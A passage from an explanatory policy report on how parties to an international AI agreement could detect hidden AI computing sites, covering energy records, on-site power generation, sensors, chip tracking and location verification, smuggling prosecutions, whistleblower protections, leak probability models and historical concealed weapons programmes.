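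In November 2026 the EIA proposed an annual energy survey of all US data centres of at least 1 MW, and it expects about 1,400 responses. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify whether answering would be compulsory, and that the EIA would publish only totals. Such a survey helps a government understand declared sites, but it can reach only operators the agency already knows about.

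The problem is worse for a treaty partner, because the suspected country holds the records. Wasil and colleagues nevertheless list energy monitoring among the methods a state can use on its own, since it could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. Koopmanschap and Barten class it as a method that needs the utility's cooperation, which fits routine monitoring better. Espionage might work in a particular case, but the parties to an agreement can't count on it, and a state hiding a data centre could falsify the records it hands over.

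National totals are easier to obtain. Wasil and colleagues cite the precedent of economists who compared China's reported economic growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth figures were too high. A similar comparison would be far too crude to expose a single AI site. Average demand in the United States is about 450,000 MW, and a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would add only 0.03%.

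### Sites that generate their own power

A data centre that generates all its own electricity does not appear in a utility's customer records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly easy way for a data centre of any size to avoid power monitoring, and Wasil and colleagues mention that a data centre could also be placed inside a power plant. Cryptocurrency miners have used similar arrangements for purely commercial reasons. According to the EIA, one mine in Pennsylvania takes its power directly from the nuclear plant next door, and others use waste gas from wells.

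On-site generation is also becoming less suspicious. In a March 2026 pledge quoted by Senator Warren's office, seven technology companies promised to "build, bring, or buy" the generation their new sites need. The White House list of signatories has since grown to 327 organisations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). Signatories can keep the pledge by buying power, so not all of them will build plants on site. But as more lawful data centres generate their own power on site, a large computing site with a small grid connection will look less unusual.

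Generating power also leaves traces. At 40% efficiency, a gas plant that supplies 130 MW burns roughly 700,000 cubic metres of gas a day, which in practice requires a pipeline. The turbines are visible from the air, as they were at xAI's site in Memphis. They also emit exhaust gases, and in the United States they may need an air permit. The EIA has applied to continue its inventory of state air permits for generators (EIA, 2026), which investigators could compare with known power plants and factories.

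Official statistics on power plants can also reveal a new customer. The EIA looked at five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where cryptocurrency miners had set up. The plants' combined output rose sharply from 2021, when the miners arrived, and so did the share of electricity used on site. This is good evidence that on-site use shows up in the statistics. However, the EIA knew which plants to look at from press articles and company reports, and a rise in output does not show what the electricity is used for.

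These traces also shrink with the size of the site. A diesel generator of the same efficiency would need about 600 litres of fuel a day to supply 0.1 MW, so one 30,000-litre tanker could keep it running for about seven weeks.

### Vibration, noise, radio emissions and intercepted traffic

Investigators who already suspect a site could place sensors near it. Intelligence agencies call this measurement and signature intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten describe three signals that such sensors might pick up:

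- Seismic sensors could detect the vibration of fans and cooling compressors. They are most useful for underground sites, which no camera can see, although damping the vibration could defeat them.
- Microphones could pick up the noise of the same machinery. Like vibration, it would confirm that something is running, but a cold store has compressors too.
- Antennas could detect electromagnetic emissions from the computing equipment itself. In principle this is more specific, since a cold store contains few computers, but other data centres and cryptocurrency mines would still be hard to rule out.

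All three need sensors close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a whole country.

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, can work from further away. A large training run produces enormous data traffic, but nearly all of it passes between chips inside the building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, outsiders could at most see occasional transfers, such as the download of a dataset or the upload of a saved copy of the model. A site cut off from the internet would not show even those. If an agency could intercept messages between the people who build and run the site, they might reveal more than the machines' traffic.

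It is hard to judge how well any of this would work. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Only the one by Scher and Thiergart includes geophysical sensing, and only two include cyber or signals intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest site that either method could detect. The agencies with the most experience of these methods have good reason to keep their results secret, because a state that knew what the sensors could detect would know which traces to suppress.

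## Counting and locating AI chips

Cooling fans, flat electrical loads and vibration become harder to detect as a site gets smaller, but a chip has a manufacturer, a serial number and a first buyer whether it ends up in a hall of 100,000 chips or in a shipping container. Partly for this reason, many researchers would rather track chips than search for buildings. Scher and Thiergart add that chips are closer than buildings to the AI work that an agreement would regulate.

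### Few makers, many resellers

An advanced AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running. Koopmanschap and Barten write that few companies can make these parts.

| Step | Companies |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML alone |
| Manufacture of advanced processors | TSMC makes almost all of them |
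| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging the processor and memory together | Mainly TSMC, with no alternative at a comparable scale |

Because so few factories make AI chips, inspectors could in principle count every new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If the count failed, the parties to an agreement could halt production.

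A chip factory's records can include every chip but list the wrong customer for some. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the chipmaker TSMC.

Chips are much harder to follow after they leave the factory. Nvidia sells some directly to the companies that use them and some to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, while others pass through a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Under US law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller intends to divert the chips, although warning signs oblige them to ask questions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December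 2026 that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

### Chips produced minus chips traced

If the total number of chips is known, a subtraction limits how many could be in hidden sites:

*untraced chips* = *chips produced* − *chips traced to an owner*

Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million (22%), Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of the remainder, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for, which they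 treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That figure is their judgement, since nobody has yet done the research.

An untraced chip is not necessarily hidden. It may be broken, in a warehouse, or owned by a university or small cloud company that has never published its purchases. Many of the chips in China are there legally. The US Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and reported in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The approvals do not show how many chips arrived, and Nvidia has since stopped selling China its H200, the most advanced chip the rules allowed.

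Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. When Epoch AI had traced 78% of the chips to a company, its map of data centres covered only 15% of them, so at least 63% of the chips had a known owner but were not in any data centre on the map.

The subtraction gives an upper limit only if the traced owners account honestly for their chips. Under an agreement between the United States and China, either government could equip a hidden site with chips that belong to a well-known domestic company. An inspector would therefore have to check the 15.7 million traced chips as well as look for the other 4.5 million.

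Small errors matter too, because the number of untraced chips is the difference between two large estimates. If true production were 5% higher than Epoch AI's figure, there would be another million untraced chips, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain after further research. Factory records would give a firmer total than outside estimates, but they would still have to cover the right products. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, which smugglers have allegedly also shipped to China.

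### What smuggling cases show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the attempts to enforce those rules are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the rules assume someone can check buyers after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but don't themselves provide either ability.

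Smugglers usually re-export chips that a shell company or distributor has legally imported into Malaysia or another country, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time.

The best-known estimate of smuggling, from the Financial Times, is that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $40,000 each, that is 25,000 to 40,000 chips, enough for a cluster several times larger than the smallest that satellite searches reliably find. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant,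 "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but he told the Senate in December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening.

The value of prosecuted cases has risen sharply. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported charges covering more than $160 million of processors, less than a fifth of the Financial Times' estimate for a single quarter. The Super Micro case, which allegedly involved $2.5 billion, followed three months later. Another case that month involved 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That would be about $283,000 per chip, so the 600 items were more likely servers with several chips each. These sums do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows the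 total amount smuggled.

How long the cases took is clearer. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips through mobile networks, describes two:

- In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged exports began in October 2022 and continued until July 2025, so the charges came 34 months after the first shipment.
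- On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that he used false paperwork about the final customer to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Some contained A100s and H100s, and others contained RTX 4090 and 5090 graphics cards.

In both cases investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records, months or years after the event. That may be soon enough for a prosecutor, but it could be far too late for a treaty partner, since 10,000 H100s could do enough computation in 34 months to pass the former US reporting threshold three times.

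Inspections have had mixed results. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The Washington Examiner reports that the group used hair dryers to remove and attach labels.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, has produced fewer public results so far. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's general counsel made that decision after someone blocked inspections of some shipments. By December 2026 the Justice Department was also investigating,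 but Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law. After about two years, even with the seller's own records, investigators had not publicly established where the chips were.

Journalists uncovered some of the trade before it reached any court. The New York Times reported that vendors were openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and the Financial Times based its estimate on its own investigation. Published accounts of these cases contain little about informants, whose role in an investigation often stays confidential.

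### Ways to check where a chip is

Avellar and Grunewald say the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a small budget and outdated technology. They say the $450 million the government has requested for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year would not fully make up the shortfall. They therefore look for checks that companies or independent auditors could carry out within about a year.

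| Check | How it works | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | An auditor follows a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Forged papers and concealed ownership |
| Remote video | Staff film the data centre, sometimes under an auditor's direction | Medium | Staged or AI-generated footage |
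| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers with a list | High | Cost, and staged equipment |
| Random return request | The owner has to send back selected chips at short notice | High | Nobody yet uses it for export control |
| Signal delay | A server times the chip's reply to a message | High | Little use while chips are in transit or storage |

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement rather than trials. They rate inspections highly even though the alleged Super Micro scheme was designed to defeat one. To counter such schemes, Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check the credentials of the company's representatives against those submitted in advance and test whether the equipment runs. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be present. BIS's export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but most buyers do not have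 to report what they currently hold.

Signal delay is the only method in the table that could check thousands of chips every day without anyone visiting them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* made an early case for it and estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

The method uses trusted computers at known locations, called landmark servers. A server sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server measures how long this took. Because the signal had to travel both ways, the chip's distance from the server can be no more than

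*maximum distance* = *signal speed* × *delay* ÷ 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the verifier. A radio link can carry a signal at nearly the full speed of light, so a verifier who wanted to allow for one would use 300,000 km a second and get 1,500 km.

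Suppose a company has promised to keep a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the same city receives the chip's reply 2 ms after sending a request. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 200 km of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because the round trip through fibre would take at least 25 ms. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, so with several servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

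Cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Every extra millisecond widens the circle by 100 km. The owner can also add delay on purpose to make the chip seem farther away. But the owner cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot produce a 2 ms reply in Kuala Lumpur.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply proves very little. Owners can therefore use reply times to meet a rule that requires them to show that their chips are in Malaysia. Reply times don't help if the rule requires someone else to show that a chip is in China, because the owner can delay the reply or send none.

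How a verifier uses the delay also matters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes converting delays from several servers into estimated distances, then calculating the chip's most likely position. This estimate can be more precise than a set of maximum distances, but it is also easier to manipulate. An owner who adds a different delay for each server can shift the estimated position, although the maximum distances would remain true.

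This location check depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If someone extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the server's messages while the chip runs in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem and expect chips to need better protection against tampering. If the key is secure, forwarding the messages from Kuala Lumpur to the chip in Shenzhen doesn't work because it takes too long.

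### Tests of location checks

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested delay measurements on chips rented from cloud companies. Their results varied with the distance to the nearest landmark.

| Test | Landmarks that gave usable timings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 168, the nearest within 79 km | Within 44 km of the stated site; all 11 false locations rejected |
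| Nvidia V100 | 167, the nearest within 298 km | Within 270 km of the stated site; all 11 false locations rejected |
| Earlier run on a chip in Sofia | 30, with no distance limit tighter than 3,168 km | Nine false locations rejected, but Reykjavik accepted |

Reykjavik is about 3,700 km from Sofia. In the B200 test, one further landmark recorded an impossibly short delay, probably because its registered location was wrong, and the researchers discarded it. A verifier therefore has to check the locations of the landmarks as well as those of the chips.

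The tests show that the method can be accurate, but not how well it resists cheating. The researchers compared their measurements with a list of false locations. Nobody moved a chip to one of those locations and tried to fake its position.

Because many rented chips do not give customers access to a secret key, Alpay and Alpay instead identified each chip by tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory. Their claim that this fingerprint prevents a computer elsewhere from answering in the chip's place seems too strong, because a full measurement of the chip's memory layout took about 2.5 seconds, while the network delays lasted milliseconds. A nearby computer could in principle answer the timing test at once and pass on the fingerprint from a distant chip afterwards. A key that signs the timed message itself avoids this problem.

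Developers have also successfully demonstrated the key-based method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach engineers are considering, in which systems regularly confirm that their neighbours are still present instead of measuring their distance from a fixed server. This would detect the theft of one server but might miss a smuggler who moved the whole group together.

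### Nvidia's tracking software

In 2025, Nvidia privately demonstrated software that estimated a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips, which have better security features, and was exploring ways to support older models, according to TRT World.

Nvidia now calls the product Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States would have to use it. The software will verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia says it will also check customers' sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

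That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, which includes other makers' products. When installation was voluntary, the customers most likely to smuggle probably did not choose it. The new requirement should reach some less willing customers. But it does not cover every type of buyer, and Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will apply, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes.

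### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

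Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could comply. According to Infobae, he recalled their answer as "yes, of course we can do it", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible, though that product may not meet every requirement of the law.

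Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version from June 2026, shows how flexible the requirement could be. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism could use timing checks, but periodic audits or declarations by a trusted company would also qualify. If a check failed to confirm a chip's location, the company might have to report this to BIS after a reasonable time for repairs. That delay should reduce false alarms from broken connections, but it would also give smugglers more time. The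 amendment would not require physical changes to chips, and the Commerce Department could waive the rules if they placed too great a burden on US competitiveness.

Some critics want stricter rules. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so owners could prepare for them. She also notes that the original bill required the first mechanisms within 180 days. Under the one-year limit, a law passed in December 2026 would not require them until December 2027.

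### Objections and replies

Security experts worry that attackers could use tracking features to break into the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares these features to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encrypted phones that the authorities could unlock. Only one commercial phone used it, and political support collapsed over the security risks. Supporters reply in the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that limits what a chip can do. That addresses the fear of a deliberate off switch, but attackers might still exploit mistakes in the tracking software. This risk should be smaller if the software relies on security features that the chips already have.

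The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law considers location methods unreliable and untested at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than hardware protections, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This argument is sound if smugglers have to break into each chip separately, but a single software flaw that exposed the keys of every chip of the same model would remove most of the deterrent.

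Privacy is a related concern. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade association ITI objected that one version of the bill raised the possibility of checking what customers run on their chips. ITI fears that foreign buyers who already distrust American technology would go elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety replies that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are, and that sites without an internet connection could use audits instead. But the June text allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, so customers would have some reason for concern even if nobody checked what they ran.

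Tracking could raise or lower chip sales. IAPS argues that reliable tracking could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries, which would let US companies sell more chips. No one has yet tested whether buyers would accept tracking in exchange for easier access.

Chinese distrust is harder to overcome. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a back door into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. The United States can impose export controls without China's consent, but a treaty would require it. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust landmark servers and keys controlled by an American company, and US officials would have the same objection to a Chinese system. A treaty would probably need servers that both sides could inspect.

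### Remote use and copied models

A chip can pass every location check while someone in another country uses it over the internet. A Chinese company that cannot import the latest chips may be able to rent them in Malaysia. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department announced a rule on such remote access on 16 November 2026. Enforcing it requires knowing who the customer is and, in some cases, what the chips are doing.

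Chip tracking also does not show where the models trained on those chips end up. Business Today reports that the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang used just 16 Nvidia A800s to train a model that identifies aircraft, warships and military sites in satellite images. Nvidia had designed the A800 to comply with the export rules then in force, so even a complete register of chips would have shown nothing wrong. The finished model is a file that its owner can copy to any country.

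## Informants, leaks and inspections

People can report things that satellite images and chip registers don't show, such as what a building is for and whether its paperwork is false. An employee may come forward, an intelligence agency may recruit one, or a supplier may notice an odd order. Inspectors can then visit the site to check. None of this needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many accomplices a state needs and how loyal they are.

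### Who would know

Training a leading AI model usually takes hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Some Chinese teams are smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, counts 199 authors for DeepSeek-V3 and 168 for Kimi K2.

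An undeclared data centre would also involve builders, guards, chip suppliers and accountants, but many of them might not realise anything was wrong. An electrician can wire a hall without knowing the government left it off a treaty declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors show employees the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. An electrician who had wired a 40 MW hall would notice if the declaration listed it as 10 MW.

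Hiding a site can require involving more people. For example, few companies know how to build data centres underwater, so a state that wanted one might have to hire outsiders. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Automating AI research could reduce the number of people further, although Baker and colleagues think people might still run the organisation and maintain the buildings.

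### A simple model of leaks

Suppose *N* people know a secret for *t* years, and each has the same chance *q* of disclosing it in any one year. The secret survives only if everyone stays silent every year, so the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*N* × *t*).

If 500 people know a secret for two years and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of exposing it, the chance of exposure is about 63%. If each person's yearly chance is four in a million, the chance of exposure is about 0.4%.

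In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated *q* from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. The last column of the table applies his estimates to the 500-person project.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *q* | Chance of exposing 500 people in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
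| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million | 0.4% |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million | 0.4% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 22% |

The estimates depend heavily on who counts as knowing the secret. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. He deliberately chose high numbers to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff, but only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis that became the best-known part of the scandal. If only those 28 had known, *q* would be about 4.4 in a thousand, and the 500-person project would have a 99% chance of exposure instead of 22%.

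The plausible values of *q* therefore differ by a factor of about a thousand, while the likely number of staff on a hidden AI project varies perhaps tenfold. When the chance of exposure is small, it is almost proportional to *q*, so the estimated chance depends largely on which value of *q* is used.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because the sample includes only three secrets that all came out, which makes *q* look too high. Grimes accepts this but thinks his generous head counts more than offset it.

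His own formula differs slightly from the one above because it limits the expected number of leaks to one a year, however many people know. It gives 54% instead of 63% when *q* is one in a thousand, and the same 0.4% when *q* is four in a million. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later fixed an error in the equations for groups that shrink over time, but the error does not affect the results for a group of constant size.

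Both formulas assume that everyone is equally likely to talk and that one person's decision doesn't affect another's. A government can choose loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families, all of which lower *q*. One disclosure may also encourage others. The model is useful for comparing projects, since halving the staff helps secrecy as much as halving the duration, but it cannot give a reliable probability for a project in a closed state.

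### What whistleblowers have done in the past

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of well-known whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, although rewards were rarely available. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers, and four of the 30 received death threats.

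At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. But in the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years, and about a quarter lasted eight years or more. Much of that time probably passed before the whistleblower found out or after the first report, which in half of all cases went to someone inside the organisation. An AI training run would probably finish in far less time.

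The sample contains only successful disclosures, so it does not show how many people knew something and kept quiet. Nearly three quarters of the cases were in the United States, where speaking out is safer than in many other countries. Still, a fifth of the cases came from the intelligence industry, so even organisations that select and train people to keep secrets have leaks.

Rewards may persuade more people to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Rewards also give people a reason to invent allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after independent confirmation.

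### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

AI whistleblowers now have some specific legal protection in California and the European Union, and US senators have proposed a federal law.

| Rule | Status | People it protects | Reports it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
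| EU AI Act, through the 2019 Whistleblower Directive | Protection from August 2026 | Current and former employees, contractors and suppliers' staff | Breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill | Introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to deal with serious dangers to public safety or national security |

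SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also give the protected employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. These protections usually wouldn't cover a technician who came across an undeclared cluster, because assessing safety risks is not part of a technician's job. California's general whistleblower law could still protect the technician if the cluster broke a law.

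The EU rules cover more people, and in November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports. However, the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a secret government project could fall outside it.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive offers a reward. Beri and Baker recommend one modelled on the SEC's, and a 2025 Senate bill proposed similar rewards for people who report chip smuggling. Domestic laws do little for someone who exposes a project run by their own government. The commentary on the draft treaty suggests that other states could offer such people asylum as well as money.

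### Interviews, spies and paper trails

An anonymous website is of little use to employees whose government may have bugged their computers. Baker and colleagues propose that employers regularly send staff to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. The employer could try to keep away the people who know the secret, but inspectors could look for missing staff by comparing the list of visitors with publications and social media profiles.

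Interviewing the technical staff of the leading AI companies could be practical. The draft treaty's commentary estimates that there are about 5,000 of them, so interviewing each one once a year would mean about 20 interviews per working day. But a small project could recruit from the tens of millions of people who may have some basic technical knowledge of AI, and it would be impossible to interview them all.

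Interviews can reveal a violation even when no interviewee intends to disclose it, because it is hard for many people to tell the same false story. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes polygraphs and research into better lie detection. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing such technology because governments could abuse it.

Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's consent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests they start with the people and organisations most likely to join a covert project, then look for signs such as hiring or payments for rented chips. Agencies could also run sting operations to find researchers or chip owners willing to take part. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from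 national intelligence agencies.

Job advertisements are more likely to expose a careless company than a secret state project, which can recruit privately. It can also be a clue when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly suspected a secret weapons project.

A secret AI project would find it hard to avoid making purchases. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a country's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centres, and asking banks to report unusual payments. In the early 2010s, a bank's report of this kind led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. A state could evade these checks by using shell companies or making its own chips.

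### Hidden weapons programmes

States have hidden weapons programmes for years, and several well-documented cases show what exposed them. They also include a serious false alarm.

| Case | Hidden activity | Time hidden | What exposed it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Research and production that broke a treaty in force since 1975 | About 14 years | The defector Vladimir Pasechnik, in 1989 | Miss: Western agencies had suspicions but did not know the scale |
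| Iraq before 1991 | Uranium enrichment | About 9 years | Defectors, and inspections after the Gulf War | Miss |
| Iraq in 2003 | None of the alleged weapons stockpiles existed | Not applicable | Searches after the invasion | False alarm |
| Iran's Natanz site | Uranium enrichment | About 17 years of research, the last two or so with a plant under construction | An exile group, in August 2002 | Miss by the IAEA, though some intelligence agencies may have known |
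| Iran's Fordow site | A smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain | About 3 years | Western intelligence, made public in September 2009 | Neither: agencies found it before it began operating |

The Soviet programme was by far the largest. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian drug developer, and it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed for years about whether this was true. Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, could explain what the organisation was really doing.

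If 30,000 people kept this secret for 14 years before one disclosed it, the disclosure rate was about 2.4 per million people per year, lower than Grimes's lowest estimate. Many of them did not know the purpose of their work, so the rate among those who did must have been higher. Even so, the case suggests that a project with hundreds of staff may not leak soon.

Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq enriched uranium in secret. The inspections were designed to check declared material, so they could do that correctly and still miss the weapons programme. An AI agreement that monitored only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

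Purchase records helped expose Iraq's biological weapons. In the 1990s UN inspectors found that the country had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. It disclosed much more after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected the following month.

In 2003 the United States and Britain went to war partly because of claims that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. An Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball had described mobile biological laboratories, which he later admitted making up. UN inspectors made hundreds of visits in the months before the invasion and found no stockpiles, but analysts who remembered what Iraq had hidden before 1991 gave these results too little weight. An informant can cause a false alarm just as a sensor can, and a history of concealment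 makes the false alarm more convincing.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A secret AI project could resemble Biopreparat: it could occupy civilian buildings, employ people with ordinary careers and have a purpose that only insiders could explain. It might also need imports that its declared work could not explain, as Iraq's programmes did.

The comparison with nuclear inspections fails on physical evidence. In 2003 Iran delayed IAEA sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building. Samples taken that August still contained particles of enriched uranium. A training run leaves no such residue in a building, and the operator can erase the logs and move the model elsewhere.

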